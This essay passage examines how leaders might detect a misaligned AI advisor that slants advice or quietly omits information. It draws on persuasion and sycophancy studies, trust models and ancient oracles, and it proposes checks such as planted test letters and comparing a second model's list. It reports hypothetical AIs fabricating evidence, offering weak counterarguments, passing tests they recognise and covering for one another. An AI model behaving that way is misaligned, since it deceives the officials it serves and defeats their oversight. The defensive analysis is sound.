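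An earlier experiment seemed to find a much larger effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated online for ten minutes against either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, participants' odds of agreeing more with it afterwards were 81.2 per cent higher than with a human opponent who had none.

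That figure combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of facing a model instead of a person. Without personal details, GPT-4's odds were already 21.9 per cent higher than a human's, though chance could explain that difference. Dividing one result by the other gives

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

so the details themselves raised the odds by about 49 per cent. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant. In September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. Their range of plausible values runs from a 3 per cent decrease to a 128 per cent increase, which includes both no effect and a small one like Hackenburg's. With only 150 debates in each arrangement, they could not tell these apart.

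The settings may explain some of the remaining gap. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to be selective with its arguments. A model that can make 25 claims in a conversation is more likely to include one that suits the person, even without prior information about her.

Personal knowledge of a leader could still help an advisor choose what to propose, an effect these experiments did not measure. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, suppose the current budget is 20 and an advisor that favours 90 thinks the leader's ideal is equally likely to be 45 or 50. Its best proposal is just under 70, which she would accept either way. Once it has seen enough of her decisions to know that her ideal is 50, it can safely propose just under 80. That leaves her almost 30 points from her ideal instead of almost 20, even though the advisor has not changed her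 mind.

All these participants were members of the public, and there is no known experiment on ministers or senior officials. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, a 2026 study, comes closer to their work by giving models real bills from the Romanian parliament, but it assessed the models' analysis and not its effect on politicians. Experience may offer some protection. In the contest with human persuaders, the models' lead was 5.4 points among people who knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But ministers must also decide many matters they know little about.

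### Repeating the same message

Robert Epstein, who ran the experiments on search suggestions, has also tested repetition. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) report three experiments with a total of 1,488 undecided American voters. Most saw material slanted towards one of two candidates, many of them three times in a row, and said after each round how they would vote. The table gives the increase in the number who would vote for the favoured candidate, compared with before the first round.

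| Imitation of | Candidates | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | Trump and Clinton | 14.3% | 20.2% | 22.6% |
| Twitter | Two Australian politicians | 49.7% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant | The same Australians | 72.1% | 91.2% | 98.6% |

Epstein and colleagues call the effect additive, but each round added less than the one before. With the imitation Alexa, there was hardly any room left for a further increase. If half the voters favoured a candidate at the start, an increase of 98.6 per cent would bring the total to 99 in every 100. The researchers deliberately chose people who knew very little about the Australian candidates, and the shifts were much smaller for Trump and Clinton, whom participants knew well. The rounds also followed one another directly, so people had little time to forget what they had seen or discuss it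 with anyone.

Much of a conversation's effect fades over months. In the British experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed their participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. One talk about the dam would probably have little influence on the minister by next year's budget, but an assistant could bring the subject up again.

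Suppose each conversation moves a leader's view by 10 points and 40 per cent of that effect remains after each month. With one conversation a month, the total effect would level off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. With one a week and the same rate of forgetting, it would reach nearly 50. The higher figure is hard to believe, because the fifth conversation would presumably repeat much of the first. Neither figure is a forecast, because the effect of repeated conversations has yet to be measured. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues name it as a question for future research.

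Longer studies of chatbots have mostly looked at other outcomes. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) asked people to discuss personal relationships with a model every day for five days, and analysed results for 992 of them. One version of the model had summaries of their earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third had neither. People came to feel closer to all three versions and to find them more competent and useful. They also became somewhat more willing to take the advice. Personal information did not increase closeness, and after the first session people were less inclined to follow advice from the two personalised versions.

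By the end, people who had used the version with memory or the one with no personal information were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week study with 1,400 American adults, reports a related effect from flattering chatbots. If a minister became similarly reluctant to ask her colleagues for advice, it would affect her agenda, because they could not suggest options her assistant had left out.

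Other studies have tracked people's opinions for a few weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that moral judgements still differed about two weeks after short conversations, but only 47 people completed the follow-up. *Talk2AI* (2026) collected conversations from 770 Italians who discussed one subject with a chatbot in each of four weeks. A minister with a misaligned assistant might get slanted advice on many subjects for years, and none of these studies examined anything close to that.

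### Ten decisions in five hundred

Small effects can also add up across different decisions, even if her opinion on any one subject never moves far. Suppose the minister makes 500 decisions a year in which she is as likely to approve as to refuse, and her assistant raises the chance of approval in each from 50 to 52 per cent. On average, she now approves 260 proposals a year instead of 250.

She would have great difficulty noticing this from the totals. Chance alone typically moves the yearly number of approvals by about 11 in either direction, so 260 would look ordinary. Suppose she wants a test that would detect the tilt four times in five and would raise a false alarm only one time in twenty. The number of decisions she needs is

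*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 4,900

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two error rates. At 500 decisions a year, this would take almost ten years, and the same test after one year would detect the tilt only about one time in seven. The calculation also assumes she knows that she would have approved exactly half without the assistant. If she had to find that out by making some decisions without it, she would need about 9,800 of each kind.

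The two-point tilt is an invented figure. The experiments measured shifts on opinion scales, not the chance that an official decides differently. Most real decisions are also less evenly balanced. If the minister is already 95 per cent sure, a slight change in emphasis will rarely alter what she does.

If one model advised fifty officials who each made 500 such decisions a year, the same tilt would change about 500 decisions a year. Fifty human advisers might be just as biased, but probably not all in the same direction. If each shifted ten decisions, with all ten going towards approval or all ten towards refusal at random, most of the shifts would cancel out, leaving a typical net change of about 70. A shared tilt would also be easier to detect, because fifty officials would make 4,900 decisions in about ten weeks. But somebody would have to combine their records and know which kind of decision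 to count.

### Advice that agrees with the leader

The tilt in this example always favours approval. Language models also tend to favour whatever the user already seems to think, which researchers call sycophancy. This might push every minister further into her own opinions.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that talking with a chatbot brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, even though the chatbot favoured their leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and for some decisions they then talked with a chatbot before choosing. The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for their leanings than against, yet the conversations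 drew the choices of the two sides 0.22 standard deviations closer together, compared with choices made without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3 per cent expected the choices to move apart.

A likely explanation is that even a sycophantic chatbot mentions something the person had not considered. Someone who leans towards a choice probably already knows several arguments for it, so an argument against it is more likely to be new. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot made people more accurate. A version instructed to be more sycophantic drew people's choices together less, though it did not push them further apart than they were without a chatbot. Sycophancy therefore did some harm, but the benefit of the information in the advice generally outweighed it.

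The result is only partly reassuring for a government that uses one model throughout. Officials whose views converge on a question with a correct answer may be getting closer to it. On questions that depend on values, they could just be adopting the model's usual opinion, and the chatbot also made people more confident on these questions. Ministers who think more alike would also be less likely to offer one another rival options.

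*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, analyses sycophancy mathematically. In its model, an AI knows more than the person it advises. It aims both to be accurate and to make her feel that things are going well for her, so it tilts its advice towards what she would like to believe. If she underestimates this tilt, she mistakes it for information. If she expects it, she can correct for the predictable part, but she still learns less because the advice varies less with the facts.

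Suppose the minister hopes the dam is sound, and her assistant writes "some wear" whether the crack is minor or serious. Even if she knows the assistant softens bad news and reads the phrase as a warning, she cannot tell how serious the crack is.

Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion does the most harm when a person's wishes and beliefs conflict, as when the minister fears the dam is failing but hopes it is not. People who know more receive less tilted and more informative advice. If that also holds outside the model, the minister's assistant will be least reliable on the subjects she knows least about, which are the ones where she most needs advice.

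These findings are compatible with the experiment because the comparisons differ. Conlon and Schwardmann compared sycophantic advice with no advice and found that the advice generally helped. Egorov and Sonin's model concerns what a person loses when an advisor tries to please her as well as inform her.

### Diviners who knew their clients

Leaders took advice from people who knew them well long before AI. Stilbides knew the Athenian general Nicias well enough to calm his fears about omens. Esarhaddon's scholars knew when he had stopped eating, and Joan Quigley advised Nancy Reagan for seven years. A diviner who knew a client this well could choose which omens to mention, remember which arguments had worked, and judge how much the client would accept.

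A minister can consult an AI assistant far more often than anyone could consult the Pythia, who was available one day a month. The assistant's advantage is smaller over a scholar at court or an astrologer on the telephone, such as Quigley. But Quigley mostly influenced the dates of events, while an assistant can contribute to every paper the minister reads, on any subject, even ones she never discusses with it.

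The assistant may also remember details about the minister that a human adviser would have forgotten, and its record can pass to a new version of the software overnight. When Nicias's seer Stilbides died, Nicias lost everything Stilbides had learned about him. But the minister may be able to inspect or delete the assistant's record, which Esarhaddon could not do with what Balasi remembered about him.

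The number of people one advisor serves is a greater difference. A seer on campaign advised one army, and Esarhaddon's scholars served one royal family. Delphi served many cities, but each consulted it rarely and usually about its own affairs. The closest precedent is the story that the Alcmaeonids paid the Pythia to tell every Spartan visitor to free Athens.

The Spartans could tell that something was unusual because the oracle's message had nothing to do with what they had asked. If fifty officials each asked a different question of a shared model with a two-point tilt, each would get a relevant answer, and they would have no obvious reason to compare their answers.

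## Whether a leader could notice what a misaligned advisor leaves out

If the fifty officials compared their answers, they might discover that their shared model was slanting all the answers. Comparing answers would not help the minister whose assistant left the engineer's letter about the cracked dam off her list, because she would have no answer to compare. Most arguments about misaligned advisors concern false statements, which a leader can at least see.

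### One falsehood among good advice

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 post on an online forum about AI risk, describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI tells him that his longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. The accusation is false, but he trusts the AI because he once dismissed its warning about an infrastructure bill and his state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Over the next month, other evidence seems to confirm the accusation. His chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think tank publishes graphs showing that the adviser's foreign policy suggestions were poor, and constituents write in about the very issue the adviser told him to ignore. AI fabricated the graphs and some of the letters. When the politician asks his AI for the case against the accusation, it gives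 him the weakest arguments.

The author thinks the main question is whether a politician would notice that anything was wrong with his AI advisor. He has good reasons to believe an AI that is usually right, and if he stops to check everything, rivals who trust theirs will work faster. The AI also filters and summarises what reaches him. For these reasons, the author thinks it is a mistake to picture AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch. The author thinks such an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, like dropping a loyal advisor, but could not convince them that one plus one is three.

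The argument depends on several conditions. The AIs do every remote job better than people and speed up AI research a hundredfold. They try hard to make officials believe particular falsehoods, either because somebody tampered with their training or because they seek power. Different AIs work together, and nobody has put safeguards in place.

A commenter replied that AIs would probably have about as much influence as technical advisers do now. Human experts exaggerate the threats in their own field and have political biases, and politicians trust them too much or too little, but this has not been fatal to democracies. The commenter expected the same of AI unless events became too complicated for leaders to follow, even with help from advisers who disagreed with one another, and the simple default choice was also catastrophic. The commenter also expected developers to control what their AIs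 said on the biggest questions, and asked what catastrophic things AIs could persuade people of that human advisers could not.

The author thought that many decisions, including decisions to distrust or fire particular advisers, could add up to a catastrophe, but had no specific one in mind. The author believed biased human advisers have done limited harm because each found it hard to influence many decision-makers, and because leaders still did most of the important thinking themselves. An AI serving many officials as both assistant and most trusted adviser would weaken both protections. The commenter accepted that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to AIs that capable, but thought the post's title was wrong because the danger was deference to competence, not persuasion.

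By the end they disagreed less about the danger than about what to call it and how capable an AI would have to be to pose it. The commenter's comparison with human experts fits the known cases better for now, since neither Trump nor Lee is known to have handed most of his thinking to a chatbot. But an omission can mislead even a leader who doesn't trust the advisor. A minister who distrusts her morning list and checks every line will still not ask about a crack she has never heard of. The comparison with human experts is also less reassuring here, because a leader can often guess what a department has left out from its interests, but has no similar way to guess what a language model has left out.

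Critics can check a false statement. Another commenter mentioned a British police force that had banned Israeli football supporters from a match. Its evidence included an earlier visit to Britain by the Israeli team, but an AI tool had invented that visit. Anyone could discover this by looking up the team's past matches. If the tool had instead left out a real visit, the evidence would have contained no false statement to check.

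Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sabotaging decisions within major governments as one way its models could raise the risk of a catastrophe. In its latest assessment, in November 2026, the company rated the overall risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

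### Croesus tests seven oracles

Ancient rulers also worried about advisors whose reasoning they could not inspect, and some devised tests. Herodotus writes that King Croesus of Lydia tested seven oracles, including Delphi, Dodona and the shrine of Ammon in Libya, before asking whether to attack Persia. He told his envoys to ask each oracle, on the hundredth day after they left, what he was doing at that moment. That day he chopped up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them together in a bronze pot. Delphi answered correctly, and he sent it enormous gifts.

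The story would have been good publicity for Delphi, so it may well be invented. But the test is well designed. Croesus knew the answer, chose something nobody would guess, and had all seven envoys ask on the same day so that the oracles had no time to copy from one another. *“The age of Socratic AI”?* (2023), a post on the blog Language Log, compares him with people today who rank chatbots on leaderboards.

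The test could show only whether an oracle would answer Croesus's questions correctly, not whether Apollo would warn him about a danger he had not thought of. It also made him too confident in the reply about Persia, that a great empire would fall. After losing his own empire, Croesus sent messengers to Delphi to complain. The Pythia answered that he should have asked a second time which empire the god meant. This was a little unfair, but he could have done it. The reply mentioned an empire without naming it, so a careful reader could see that something was missing. The minister's list gives no such sign that the engineer's letter has been left out.

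She could adapt the test by having a trusted aide plant a made-up letter in her mail, reporting a crack, to see whether the assistant lists it. This would test whether the assistant raises matters, and she would learn something important if it repeatedly ignored such letters. But the aide can only plant problems that somebody has thought of, and a misaligned assistant that recognised a planted letter would list it and pass the test.

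AI developers already face this difficulty in their own tests. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than its other recent models did. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. The oracles could also have suspected a test, because the Lydian envoys asked what their king was doing that day, and few petitioners can have asked such a question.

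### Athens asks a second time

In 480 BC, as the Persian king Xerxes led a huge army towards Greece, the Athenians sent envoys to Delphi. Herodotus reports that the Pythia told them to leave their city and flee to the ends of the earth. The envoys despaired until Timon, a leading man of Delphi, advised them to return to the oracle with olive branches, as people did when begging for mercy. They told Apollo they would stay in his temple until they died unless he gave them a better answer. The Pythia then said that a "wooden wall" would survive and that "divine Salamis", an island near Athens, would destroy women's sons.

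The envoys wrote this down and took it home, where the assembly argued about it. Some older citizens thought the wooden wall was the Acropolis, which had once had a thorn hedge around it. Others thought it meant the fleet, but the professional interpreters of oracles took the last lines to mean that Athens would lose a sea battle at Salamis. The interpreters wanted the Athenians to abandon the country and settle somewhere else. The politician Themistocles answered that Apollo would have called the island "cruel", not "divine", if Athenians were going to die there. The assembly sided with him, and the Greeks won at Salamis. Historians disagree about how much of the two responses is genuine.

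The Athenians' procedure was better than Croesus's in one way. They asked again and got a reply they could use, then debated it in public, where someone who disagreed with the experts' reading could challenge it. A debate can also add an option, as when Themistocles argued for a battle that the interpreters wanted to rule out.

But the Athenians already knew about everything they were debating, including Xerxes' invasion, without the oracle's help. They could consider fighting at sea only because Themistocles had persuaded them a few years earlier to spend the silver from a rich new seam in the state mines on warships. He had justified the ships by a quarrel with Aegina, a nearby island, so the most important option of 480 BC came from a decision about a different conflict.

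A minister can likewise reject an AI assistant's first answer and ask for another, and she can send the second to colleagues who will argue about it. If her list has four items, both checks will help her with those four.

### Sennacherib separates his diviners

Sargon II of Assyria died on campaign in 705 BC, and his men could not recover his body for burial, which Assyrians considered a terrible sign. In a damaged text written in the voice of his son Sennacherib, the new king suspects that Sargon offended the gods by honouring those of Assyria above those of Babylonia. He divides his diviners into groups that cannot meet or speak to one another. Each group puts the question to the gods by examining a sacrificed animal, and all of them report a firm yes.

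Many scholars think someone at the court of Sennacherib's son Esarhaddon wrote the text to support Esarhaddon's rebuilding of Babylon, which Sennacherib had destroyed. If so, the text is better evidence of what Assyrians considered a sound inquiry than of what Sennacherib did.

The reasoning behind separating the diviners is good. If there were three groups and each was guessing, all three would say yes only one time in eight, while a single group would say yes half the time. The separation also stopped the diviners from agreeing on a story, but each group could still work out what the king wanted to hear because they all received the same leading question.

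If Bel-ushezib told Esarhaddon the truth, Sennacherib's astrologers had secretly agreed to call every bad sign obscure. Sennacherib knew how to catch diviners colluding over an answer by separating them and questioning each group, but this method may not catch astrologers who agree to keep quiet. He would have to know that an eclipse had happened before he could question them about it.

Croesus checked whether an oracle was accurate, the Athenians checked what a reply meant, and Sennacherib checked whether his experts had conspired. In each case the ruler or city already had a question, and none of these checks would have led them to a new one.

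### How much weight to give the advice

A leader who cannot find out whether an advisor is misaligned can still decide how much its advice should change what she does. Dworczak and Smolin (2026) derive the best rule for this in *Robust Trust*. In their model, an advisor learns something about the state of the world and reports it to a person who has to act. With a known probability *α*, the advisor is aligned and reports truthfully. Otherwise, it can send any message. The person wants the best result she can guarantee, so she assumes a misaligned advisor would try to harm her as much as possible.

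Suppose a dam is either sound or unsafe, the minister starts from even odds, and the assistant knows the truth. She is 80 per cent confident that the assistant is aligned. If it is misaligned, the worst it can do is report the opposite of the truth. A report of "unsafe" would then be right 80 per cent of the time, so she should act as if the dam has an 80 per cent chance of being unsafe, even if the assistant claims to be certain.

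Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best rule always works this way. The person has a "trust region", a set of reports that she takes at face value. When a report falls outside it, she acts as if she had received the closest one inside, meaning the one whose recommended action would serve her best if the outside report were true. A lie can then move her only as far as the edge of the region.

They also calculate when an adviser is worth consulting. If there are only two possible states, the adviser has to be more likely aligned than not. With more states, the required probability can be much lower. Suppose the crack has four equally likely causes and the assistant knows the real one. Without the assistant, the minister would guess correctly a quarter of the time. If she follows it, she will be right at least whenever it is aligned, so consulting it helps as long as *α* is above 25 per cent.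 When she has only two possible actions and no information of her own, the best rule is generally to follow the advice completely or to ignore it.

In their model, the person should never show the adviser her private information. An assistant that can read the minister's mail and diary already has such information, and could tailor a false report to what she knows.

Even a report that agrees with all the facts she has can be disastrous. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, give an example from medicine. Doctors know that a risky treatment helps 40 per cent of patients and harms the rest. Some characteristic divides the patients into a group of 40 per cent and a group of 60 per cent, and the doctors ask an AI how it relates to the treatment. In truth, the smaller group is exactly the group that needs it. A misaligned AI reports instead that nobody in the smaller group needs it and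 that two-thirds of the larger group do. This matches the doctors' figure, because

2/3 × 60% = 40%

The doctors therefore see nothing wrong. They treat everyone in the larger group, and none of those patients benefit.

Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit how many cases the AI can affect. If doctors know that only a quarter of patients need the treatment, and give the AI information that separates just 1 per cent of patients from the rest, it can cause at most 1 per cent of patients to receive the treatment unnecessarily. This limit also means that an honest AI could do much less good.

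### When silence counts as an answer

Neither model covers the case of the missing letter. Dworczak and Smolin assume fixed lists of possible states and actions, both of which the person knows before the adviser reports anything. If the cause of the crack is not among the four on the minister's list, she can follow their rule perfectly and still repair the wrong thing. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the doctors supply the patients, so the AI cannot leave one out. The minister would also have to know the probability that her assistant is aligned, which nobody can currently estimate with much confidence.

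She can bring some omissions within the first model, though, by asking a standing question. Suppose she is responsible for 200 dams, each with a 5 per cent chance of developing a serious fault this year, and she tells the assistant to report every fault it finds in the files. Silence about a dam now means "no fault found". If she is 80 per cent confident that the assistant is aligned, and a misaligned one would hide every fault, then a dam it has not mentioned has a fault with probability

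(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2) ≈ 1%

The risks are not spread evenly, though they look reassuring for any single dam. She can expect about ten faults a year, with a four-in-five chance that the assistant reports them all and a one-in-five chance that it reports none.

A misaligned assistant that reported no faults would give itself away, because 200 such dams would all stay sound in fewer than one year in 25,000. If it reported eight of the ten faults, she would probably not notice the omission. The number of faults typically varies by about three from year to year, so eight would look ordinary, much as ten extra approvals did among five hundred decisions.

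This works only because she thought to ask about dams and had a rough idea of how many faults to expect. Governments have other checks, but most are not designed to catch omissions.

### Keeping AI out of the memo

Irish ministers decide most important business from memos for Government, the papers that departments submit to the cabinet. Ged Nash, a Labour member of parliament, asked each department how it used AI, and The Irish Times reported the replies. Departments commonly barred AI from writing official documents, but their rules differed. Finance bars AI-generated memos, speeches and parliamentary answers, and allows AI only as an aid. Agriculture does not permit AI for policy documents at all. Transport allows AI to produce first drafts of some official documents if staff review and approve the final version. The children's department requires staff to disclose AI-generated content.

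These rules reduce some effects of suggested wording. They also make a named official responsible for every sentence, which should discourage people from forwarding text they have not read.

Omissions usually happen before anyone starts writing. The Department of Public Expenditure keeps AI-generated text out of its memos but lets staff use AI for initial background research. The Department of Enterprise allows it for research and for "supporting decision making", and the Department of Education has been testing a tool that summarises content and searches for information. If a summary leaves out an important fact, an official can write the whole memo herself, check it against her notes and still send the cabinet a paper that omits that fact. Disclosure would be more useful if it covered research as well as text, because a minister who knew that AI had selected the background reading could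 ask someone to review the material it left out.

### Keeping the questions and the answers

On 28 October 2026 two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump about his reported use of Grok. They told him that the prompts he and his staff had entered, and the outputs they had received, were presidential records that the law required him to keep. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* reports that they also asked, among other things, whether the White House kept records of conversations on commercial chatbots, whether suppliers could see them or train models on them, and how the White House logged and audited what staff typed. They requested a private briefing by 11 November, but as members of the minority party they could not force the White House to give one.

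A White House official told Politico that the administration keeps all the records the law requires, according to The Korea Times. What the law requires is in dispute. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 made a president's official papers public property, but in April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the act was unconstitutional, as House Democrats' Litigation Task Force recounts in announcing its support for a lawsuit by historians. Raskin and Garcia both signed on to that effort, so they have taken a side in the dispute as well as criticizing Grok. Axios' *Inside Trump's assault on public records* (2026) reports that watchdogs and historians are also concerned about access to records. The National Archives separately advises other government agencies to keep AI results as records when they rely on them to make decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s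 AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

For conversations that a leader starts, such as Trump's with Grok or Lee's with Gemini, prompts and outputs are most of what an investigator needs.

They are not enough for an assistant that writes a morning list from a standing instruction. To find the engineer's letter, an investigator would also need a log of every document the assistant opened, to compare what it read with what it passed on. Such a log is technically easy to keep, but somebody has to read it, and that would most likely happen in an inquiry after the dam has failed.

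### Asking a second model

A government could have two models from different companies read the same mail and separately list the matters that need the leader's attention. A letter that appears on only one list would stand out. This improves on Sennacherib's method because it compares which matters the models select, not just how they answer a question.

How much a second model helps depends on why the first missed the letter. If each model independently overlooks one important letter in ten, both will overlook only one in a hundred. If they share a blind spot, the second may miss nearly everything the first does. The six models that all recommended the same five brands of drill suggest that models can share blind spots, though recommending drills is a different task from sorting mail.

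*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises the possibility that misaligned models with different goals would still cover for each other. The author is unsure whether they would, and also doubts that one model would usually be in a position to expose another. A second model that sees only the first one's summary of the leader's mail cannot restore what the summary left out, so it needs its own access to the mail.

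The author has some hope for AI debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a person judges between them. Like debate in the Athenian assembly, it could reveal a good deal about a question that has already been raised, but somebody still has to choose which question to debate.

### Writing her own list first

The minister could take five minutes each morning to write down what she thinks needs her attention before she opens the assistant's list. If it had rained for a week and she had written "dams", she would easily notice that the assistant's list left them out. She can do the same with options. If she had written down 50 million before she saw the choice between 79 million and the current 20 million, she would have asked why 50 million was missing.

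Unlike the other checks, this one needs no new staff or software. It also protects her judgement from the assistant's wording, since she forms a view before reading any of it. But it can reveal an omission only if she already had the missing item in mind. It is most useful to an experienced minister and least useful to one in her first month, who depends more on the assistant. If most of what she knows comes from the assistant's lists, her own lists will increasingly resemble them.

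A leader should write down broad subjects as well as specific matters. Even if she has never heard of the crack on the north side of a dam, she can write "anything wrong with any dam". If the advisor then reports nothing, it is in effect saying that no dam has a problem, which somebody can check.

### People who read the mail themselves

Esarhaddon's astrologers could expose a false report about Venus because they could all see the sky. The nearest equivalent in a minister's office is an aide who reads a random selection of the week's original letters in full and checks whether the important ones are on the assistant's list. The more of them the assistant has hidden, the more likely he is to find at least one missing.

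| Letters he reads | One letter hidden | Two hidden | Ten hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 19% | 66% |
| 50 | 25% | 44% | 95% |
| 100 | 50% | 75% | almost 100% |

One aide could reasonably read 20 letters a week, and would quickly notice if the assistant kept dropping important ones. This makes the reading a good check on carelessness and poor training, which are the most likely causes of omissions today. It is unlikely to catch an assistant that behaves perfectly until the one letter that matters, because the aide would have to read half the mail to have an even chance of finding that letter. The post about persuasive AIs makes the same point about lies, since the AI needs to succeed only occasionally while people have to be vigilant constantly.

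A leader is more likely to notice omissions if he chooses which letters to check himself. If he reads every letter from the ministry's own engineers and a sample of the rest, he will see their letter about the dam. A misaligned assistant would then have to limit its omissions to letters from people whose letters nobody had thought he should always read.

The engineer is in a better position than any of them to notice the omission. The minister cannot see that his letter is missing, but he knows that he sent it and that nobody has replied. If her office numbers every letter and tells the sender within a week whether a person has read it, he can find out that nobody has and telephone. This protection works only if somebody outside the office knows about the problem and is stubborn enough to pursue it. A person must also answer the telephone, because an assistant that screened the letters could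 screen the complaints too.
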